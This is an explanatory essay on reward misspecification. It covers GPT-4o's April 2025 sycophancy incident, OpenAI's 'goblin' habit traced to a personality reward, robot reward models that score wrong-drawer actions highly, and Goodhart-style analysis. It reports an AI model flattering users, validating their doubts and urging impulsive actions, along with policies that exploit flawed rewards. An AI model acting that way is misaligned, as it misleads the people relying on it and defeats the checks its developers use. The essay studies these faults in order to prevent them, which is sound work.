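OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of sycophancy, the habit of praising people or agreeing with them when they need a correction. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts,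 fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not say what the primary signal measures.

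OpenAI presumably trained a model to predict the thumbs ratings, as Han and colleagues did with heart reactions at Meta, but its account does not mention this step.

Giving users' approval a small weight in the reward can be harmless even if a larger weight would be harmful. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the signal from users scores the flattering one 0.4 higher. With 20% of the weight on the users' signal, the honest answer still scores 0.08 higher overall. With 40%, it scores 0.04 lower. Two changes that each shifted 20% of the weight to the users' signal could therefore pass when tested separately, yet favour the flattering answer when combined.

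Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them into one model. The April update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and thought all of these changes might have contributed.

Other accounts put more of the blame on users' approval. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

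OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested 14 models on messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Adding the profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were artificial, so the effect in ChatGPT could be quite different in size.

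### Why the tests passed

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. HH became the April update.

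These tests could not reveal the fault because they measured the same approval that training had raised. If people give a thumbs up to flattery, a more flattering model scores better on the reward signal and does better with users. The A/B result was evidence that the signal predicted users' reactions, but not that those reactions identified good answers. Asking people directly about quality might not have helped much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the sycophantic model more.

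In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues measured the problem with an A/B test of three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Each chatbot received at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

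The version that ranked best on hearts alone kept saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The team found the fault by reading conversations, and that version also scored lower on the separate helpfulness model.

OpenAI has experienced staff try out each new version of the model, a step it calls a "vibe check". It reports that some testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. By both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the A/B results were good.

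Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The rollback only partly fixed the fault, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering.

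### When optimisation increases agreement

Researchers had linked sycophancy to human ratings before this incident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic.

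They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let $p$ be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Ideal training with a KL penalty reweights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $m_1$ is the average of this factor over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is its average over the corrections, the probability of agreement changes by

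$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement therefore grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer has a reward of 1.0 and every correction 0.5. At $\beta=0.5$, $m_1$ is 7.39 and $m_0$ is 2.72, so agreement rises from 30% to 54%. If the model starts out agreeing only 1% of the time, the same reward raises agreement to 2.7%. Models that confidently know the right answer are therefore less affected.

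When optimisation is weak, the comparison depends only on the two groups' average rewards. When it is strong, rare high scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 2. At $\beta=1$, $m_1$ is 2.72 and $m_0$ is 1.64, so agreement grows. At $\beta=0.2$, where optimisation is stronger, they are 148 and about 2,200, so agreement shrinks. The reverse can happen if a few flattering answers score extremely high.

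The gap in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections comes from raters' comparisons of the two. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer. A 60% preference for agreement, for example, gives a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41.

Optimisation may not increase agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other one in ten endorse something dangerous and win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections and weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

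Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

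They then applied best-of-n to a different model's answers. As $n$ grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on those where corrections had scored higher. The same optimiser can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the reward. A PPO-trained version of that model was also more sycophantic than its starting point over the full set of prompts.

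The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of these changes. The agreeing and correcting answers were written under different instructions, so the reward models may have responded partly to a more encouraging or assertive style. The reward models were also small open models, with at most about 7 billion parameters, so ChatGPT's reward signals could behave differently.

To stop sycophancy from growing, developers could subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if $m_1$ is already the smaller. In the 30% example, the penalty is 0.5, which makes the two kinds of answer score the same and returns agreement to 30%. A larger penalty would reduce agreement below its starting level. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction changes the trained policy as little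 as possible, but they do not test it in training. The correction also requires a detector for agreement and a way to know which claims are false. The detector can make mistakes, which the policy would learn to exploit.

### Do raters really prefer flattery?

Human ratings favour agreement less consistently than this account might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices between two answers. They subtracted the share of cases in which the preferred answer was less agreeable than the other from the share in which it was more agreeable. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right.

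The exceptions matter more for the GPT-4o case. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, the difference was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

In Chatbot Arena, as with ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, ordinary users judge answers in their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophantic rewards than independent labelling, because users with a misconception will tend to prefer answers consistent with it. The difference between the datasets doesn't test this conjecture, because their questions, raters and instructions all varied.

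Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded answers that "validate their views". The social harmony criteria rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections", even when the user was wrong about the facts.

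For each of 20 values, the team trained one small model on criteria that favoured the value and another on criteria that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when training emphasised the values and 36.9% when it suppressed them. This three-point gap shows that a judge can reward flattery without any human giving a thumbs up. It does not indicate how common or large the effect is in ordinary training, because the team chose values likely to cause sycophancy.

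### The goblins and the Nerdy personality

The other fault was mostly harmless, but OpenAI took much longer to find its cause. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for both words to be included. The increase did not seem alarming until it became much larger with GPT-5.4.

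Many of the creatures appeared in conversations with users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average non-Nerdy response. The prompt explained part of this, but the habit had grown from model to model, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

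Investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare the rewards given to answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task, so a difference in reward could not be due to the creatures appearing in tasks where scores were higher anyway. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

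OpenAI does not disclose whether this signal was learned from human ratings. It could have come from a model trained on such ratings, a language model following written criteria, or something else. The case may therefore not involve a learned critic, but any signal that scored the same outputs highly would push a policy in the same direction.

The comparison also leaves some doubt about whether the word "goblin" itself raised the scores, because answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again would separate the effect of the word from that of the playfulness, but OpenAI does not report such a test. Either effect would make goblins more common, because a policy gradient reinforces the whole answer.

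A preference can affect training even when it makes up only a small part of the score. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored each answer with two AI judges that had different preferences, then split the reward into the average of the two scores and a part that depended on the difference between them. The second part accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but it carried one judge's preference into the trained model. Removing it stopped the transfer in both set-ups where this was tested. Such effects can be fragile, though, as in another set-up the transfer appeared with only one of three wordings of the same preference.

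### How the habit spread to other answers

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that prompt. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning them tripled from 1% to 3%, the share of other answers mentioning them would also roughly triple, from 0.01% to 0.03%. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

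Reused training data can then spread the habit. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, and the model begins to mention goblins more often. Some of these answers become fine-tuning examples, so the next model learns the habit by imitation.

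Suppose that one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin and that a round of reinforcement learning doubles the rate to two in 1,000. If the next model's fine-tuning examples mention goblins at this new rate, that model starts at two in 1,000, and another doubling takes it to four. Removing the faulty reward would stop the doubling, but a model trained on the old examples would still start out mentioning goblins too often.

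OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This supports the explanation, but OpenAI does not report how much of the spread came from reused data and how much directly from reinforcement learning.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they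 are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

### A wrong measure and an accidental preference

The users who gave a thumbs up to flattery presumably liked it, so a reward model could have predicted their ratings perfectly and still caused the GPT-4o fault. The mistake was to treat approval as a measure of good advice. More ratings from the same users would not have corrected it, just as extra labels would not have fixed the simulated robot hand's false grasp. OpenAI needed a different measurement, such as a test with claims known to be false, or ratings from users who had since found out how the advice turned out. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

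The goblins were a side effect of rewarding a playful style, which OpenAI did want. A score could encourage that style without favouring any particular creature, so the company could remove the preference and still reward playfulness. The habit was also easy to measure by counting how often creature words appeared. Sycophancy is harder to count, because "you're right" is a good answer when the user is right.

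If the Nerdy signal came from human ratings, the two faults would be more alike. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and a rater who saw only one answer might reasonably have preferred it. The word became irritating through repetition across answers, which scoring one answer at a time cannot measure.

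## Robots trained on learned visual rewards

ChatGPT's users rate millions of answers for free, but a robot that practises opening a drawer gets no such ratings. Someone has to watch and mark each attempt, or write a formula for success and add sensors to measure it. To avoid this work, robot developers have begun to use visual reward models, which score an attempt from camera frames and a written instruction.

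A learned visual reward can be wrong because the camera misses something, as when a simulated hand in 2017 only appeared to hold an object. In 2026 researchers measured a different fault, in which robots performed the requested action on the wrong object.

### From camera frames to a score

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built Robometer, a visual reward model, from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They insert a marker into the input after each of eight video frames. The network's internal representation at each marker depends only on the instruction and the frames up to that point. Small added networks use this representation to estimate the robot's progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability that it has completed the task. In one test, a robot dropped a pen on its way to a pen holder, and Robometer's progress estimate fell sharply. Given two videos,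 the model also predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model, also called RoboReward, built from the same family of models in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It gives one mark for the whole attempt. A mark of 1 means that nothing relevant to the instruction has changed, and 5 means that the final state meets every requirement.

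### How far the labels are human ratings

Robometer's training data contain 1,059,370 recordings of robots and people, and a program computed most of the labels. In a successful demonstration, a frame's progress label is its position in the recording, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. The last frame also gets a label for success. Operators often keep recording after the task is done, so the researchers watched ten recordings from each source and set a cutoff for that source by hand, which took about two minutes.

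The comparisons between videos followed simple rules: a demonstration ranked above a failed attempt at the same task, a video that matched the instruction above a video of another task, and a video played forwards above one that ran partly backwards. Human scores came from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score how far each attempt got. RoboArena supplied 12,379 of the recordings, or 1.2%. Robometer's data also include RoboReward's training set, which contains more RoboArena scores.

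RoboReward has 45,072 training examples, of which 7,337 (16%) have human scores from RoboArena. The rest began as successful demonstrations, which Lee and colleagues gave a score of 5. To create failures, they kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Language models wrote instructions to fit each score from 1 to 4 and checked the results. The team also cut successful videos short and gave them lower scores. People checked only the 2,831 test examples, with one person checking each.

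RoboReward is therefore only partly a model of human ratings, and Robometer only marginally. People performed many of the demonstrations but scored only a minority of the attempts. Rules and other models supplied the rest of the labels.

Both models did well in their developers' tests. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.665 of a mark on average, the smallest error among 22 models. When it supplied the reward for training a real robot arm to open a drawer, success rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person gave the reward (20 trials per figure). In simulation, reward models that were more accurate on held-out attempts trained better policies (correlation 0.83). This supports the common practice of trusting a reward model that separates successes from failures.

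Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave full marks to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. In their experiment, training with RoboReward raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 55%, while Robometer raised it to 85%. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, examined three reward models for robots and found that all of them gave too much reward to unsafe or careless behaviour and to shortcuts that only appeared to complete the task. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recordings of failure, which are costly to collect and which developers often filter out or withhold.

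### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested what happens when a policy trains against these models. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer started partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and failed to open the middle one. They judged each attempt by the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, so the measurement did not depend on the reward model.

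The policy was a diffusion policy, which generates movements the way a diffusion model generates pictures. It had learned from demonstrations and never trained on a learned reward. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it with PPO for 5,040 attempts per run, using Robometer's probability of success at the last frame as the reward. In control runs, the reward was the true completion, which is the distance the middle drawer had opened as a share of 54 mm. Everything else stayed the same, including the 512 evaluation seeds, which fix the random choices in each test attempt.

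The first row of the table gives the starting rates, and the other rows give changes in percentage points. The 95% intervals extend about three to five points either way.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
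| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased wrong-drawer failures by more than any of the five control runs. If the reward made no difference, a separation this complete would occur less than 1% of the time. Three more runs with each reward gave the same result. The policies trained on Robometer and on true completion also ended at nearly the same KL distance from the starting policy, so stronger optimisation does not explain the difference.

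The recipe in the table is Robometer's published recipe for training robots. It rewards predicted progress at every step and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of recorded attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. They tested three training runs for each reward, with 40 trials per run, and mixed the conditions in random order. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials with the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards has a 95% interval from about 4 to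 25 points, so its direction is much better established than its size.

### A good average that hid a bad subset

The reward model separated successes from failures, and success rose during training, which are the two things a developer would normally check.

The usual measure for the first check is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than guessing, and against all other failures it was 0.914.

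The overall AUROC is an average of the other two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 (17%) were wrong-drawer failures, and $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$. In most of the other failures, the robot achieved little, which is easy to recognise. If half of the failures had involved the wrong drawer, the same two AUROCs would have given an overall figure of about 0.73. The overall figure therefore partly reflects how often the starting policy fails in obvious ways.

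To test whether the word "middle" affected Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average scores for both successes and wrong-drawer attempts fell below 0.02, so the scores did depend on the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward made the same mistake by a smaller margin.

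Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene. This seems sensible, but RoboReward's results suggest that the examples must be chosen carefully. Its training data already included instructions, written by language models, about objects that the robot had not handled, and the resulting model still gave wrong-drawer failures almost full marks. Two drawers that differ only in position may be much harder to tell apart than a pepper and a pot.

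### When a failure grows along with success

The second check passed because successes and wrong-drawer failures both replaced attempts in which the robot achieved little. Luo and colleagues explain this with the reweighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy. Under this reweighting, weak optimisation makes an outcome more common when its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace.

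On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other outcome, so its score should be compared with the average over all attempts, which was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. The values in the table are calculated with the formula, using $\beta = 0.5$ and treating every attempt as if it had the average score for its outcome.

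| Outcome | Average score | Before training | Formula, β = 0.5 | After training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

The value of $\beta$ is only an illustration, so the close match in size means little, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on $\beta$. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though Robometer scores them slightly below successes, because most of the attempts they replace score much lower.

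Luo and colleagues made a more careful calculation by reweighting the 512 recorded attempts until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. The actual increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. Reweighting can't account for behaviour that the starting policy never showed, which may be why it underestimated the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

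They also repeated the experiment with another drawer layout and a policy already trained against both reward models, and Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. They then compared the same test attempts before and after training, over five runs. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only about 50 attempts went from success to the wrong drawer, and about 50 went from the wrong drawer to success.

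Stronger optimisation can lower the success rate if the reward model gives its highest scores to the wrong outcome. In a more restricted set-up, the team froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that chose the policy's starting noise from 24 fixed patterns. In one run with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4, so this fault would have shown up in the success rate.

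### Predicting which layout would go wrong

Luo and colleagues had fitted their rule to known results, which is weak evidence, so they also made predictions before training on a second task. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked each cube equally often, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. Stacking the decoy therefore replaced stacking the red cube, so the scores to compare were those of these two outcomes.

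Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions. With the near-red decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, so the rule predicted that wrong stacks would increase. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and correct ones 0.73, so the rule predicted no increase.

The third layout again had the decoy in the second position, but training alternated between the near-red decoy and the blue one. Robometer gave blue stacks very low scores, and the policy had the same position preference with either decoy. The red cube's position had the higher average score across the two decoys, so the rule again predicted no increase.

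| Position of the red cube | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Each result comes from three runs with Robometer. In the first layout, training on true success eliminated the wrong stacks, so the task itself did not cause the increase. In the other two layouts, training on Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Whether training on a reward model does harm can thus depend on how the scene is arranged.

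These tests are good evidence for the rule, but applying it takes some judgement. In the second layout, wrong stacks scored well above the average of all attempts, which was 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawers would have predicted an increase in wrong stacks, but they disappeared. To choose the right comparison, a developer has to know which outcomes the policy trades against each other.

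### Checking a reward before training

Developers can apply this rule before training because it uses only the starting policy's attempts. They run the policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score it with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the outcomes they can replace, training will probably make them more common.

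The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, about a tenth or less of a single training run. Its predictions held in all nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward in the main experiments, although the team made two of these predictions after training. On a real robot, a person can label the videos. When Luo and colleagues scored videos of the starting policy's 120 real trials, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too.

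It can only detect a kind of failure that someone has thought to label. A developer who had never considered the upper drawer would have counted those attempts as ordinary failures.

### Putting the other objects back

Weaker optimisation doesn't fix a reward that fails the check, because wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues instead removed the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, their program recreates the scene at each of the eight frames, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the same instruction. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show its arm moving in front of an unchanged cabinet.

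This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes stayed at about 0.61. Training on the new scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-drawer failure rate by only 1.9 points, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking layout that had gone wrong, three runs ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary training on Robometer. The success rates were about the same.

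Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the reset caused the improvement. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction moved more than 1 mm, made training fail. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer more than 1 mm, and after training with this rule, only 25 of 512 attempts succeeded. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction also failed, because the difference ranked most wrong-drawer failures above successes.

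Resetting the other objects stops the robot from being rewarded for side effects, but it also hides any damage to those objects, so the robot isn't penalised for it. If the instruction did not mention a glass, a robot that opened the correct drawer and knocked over the glass would get the same score as one that left it standing.

It also requires a simulator, or another complete record of the scene, and a way to identify the objects named in the instruction. The policies that ran on the real robot had trained in simulation, where both were available. For a robot that learns in a real kitchen, someone would have to reconstruct the scene from camera images, which could introduce new errors.

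The experiments cover two tasks, and only the drawer task ran on a real robot. They used policies trained for a single task, whereas developers increasingly fine-tune general-purpose robot models. The starting policies succeeded in only about a fifth of attempts, which matters because the rule depends on how often the robot fails in obvious ways. If the drawer policy had started with 80% successes, 5% wrong-drawer failures and 15% other failures, and each outcome had kept the same average score, the overall average would have been 0.57. Wrong-drawer failures, at 0.61, would still have scored above that average, but by so little that they would have grown much more slowly.

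## Why optimisation magnifies a critic's errors

Robometer gave the wrong drawer too high a score before training began, and training then made that failure more common. To see when this happens with critics in general, we can write a critic's score for an output as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the output's true quality and $X$ is the critic's error. Optimisation raises the average of $U$, but its effect on $V$ depends on how large the errors can get and how they relate to quality.

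### Selection on noise

In the simplest case the error is noise: it is independent of quality, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues prove that an output with score $u$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \big(u - \mathbb{E}[V] - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

If quality and error both average zero and have equal variances, the fraction is 1/2. An output that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, so half of the apparent gain is real. This is because quality and error have the same distribution, and neither is likely to have contributed more to a high score.

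Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has, on average, a score of about 3.5 and a true quality of about 1.8. A perfect critic would have picked an answer with a quality of 2.5, so the noisy critic still achieves about 70% of the possible gain.

In this model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, however noisy the critic is, so harder selection never lowers expected quality. Even if the noise has nine times the variance of quality, a tenth of the gain in score is real. The declines in quality seen in experiments must therefore have another cause, as Gao and colleagues conclude about their own curves.

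A developer who knows how noisy each score is can correct for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, suggests doing this with Bayes' rule. If all the scores are equally noisy, the correction shrinks them by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. It helps when the noise varies, because it can then change the ranking. For example, suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An answer that scores 4 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected quality of 2.0, while one that scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 2.4.

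### When true quality turns down

Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{U/\beta}$. Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$ stand for the strength of optimisation. Differentiating the average quality with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[V] = \mathrm{Cov}(U,V) = \mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V,X),$$

where the variance and covariances are those of the current policy's outputs. If error is independent of quality, the last term is zero and quality can't fall. It falls exactly when the errors favour worse outputs so strongly that they outweigh the remaining variation in quality.

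The chatbot with three possible answers shows how this happens. The good answer has a quality of 0.8, the flattering one 0.7 and the poor one 0.1. The critic scores the good and poor answers correctly but gives the flattering one 0.9.

| β | Share of flattering answers | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 53% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
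| 0.12 | 63% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 85% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.70 |

At the start, the variance of quality is 0.099, mostly because the poor answers are so much worse than the others. At $\beta = 0.05$ the poor answers have gone and the variance is 0.0013, while the covariance of quality and error is −0.0026. Early on, optimisation mainly removes poor answers, which the critic scores correctly. Once they have gone, the only choice left is the one the critic gets wrong. (Luo and colleagues' comparison of average scores is the same rule for weak optimisation, applied to one kind of outcome at a time.)

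Correlation between quality and error isn't enough to produce such a turn. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse correlated errors when quality and error together follow a bell curve. If $a$ is the variance of quality, $b$ the variance of error and $c$ their covariance, outputs that score above a high threshold $m$ have an average quality of about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

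The assumption that quality varies more than error keeps $a+c$ positive, because $c$ can't be lower than $-\sqrt{ab}$. Without that assumption, the coefficient can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 when $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$. However, such a critic would already be misleading before any optimisation. For quality to rise and then fall, the relationship between score and quality has to change during optimisation.

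Even where quality keeps rising, the critic becomes less informative about the outputs that remain. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all outputs but only about 0.2 among those that score above 7.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

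| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for noise | The best of 100 answers, judged by a noisy critic |
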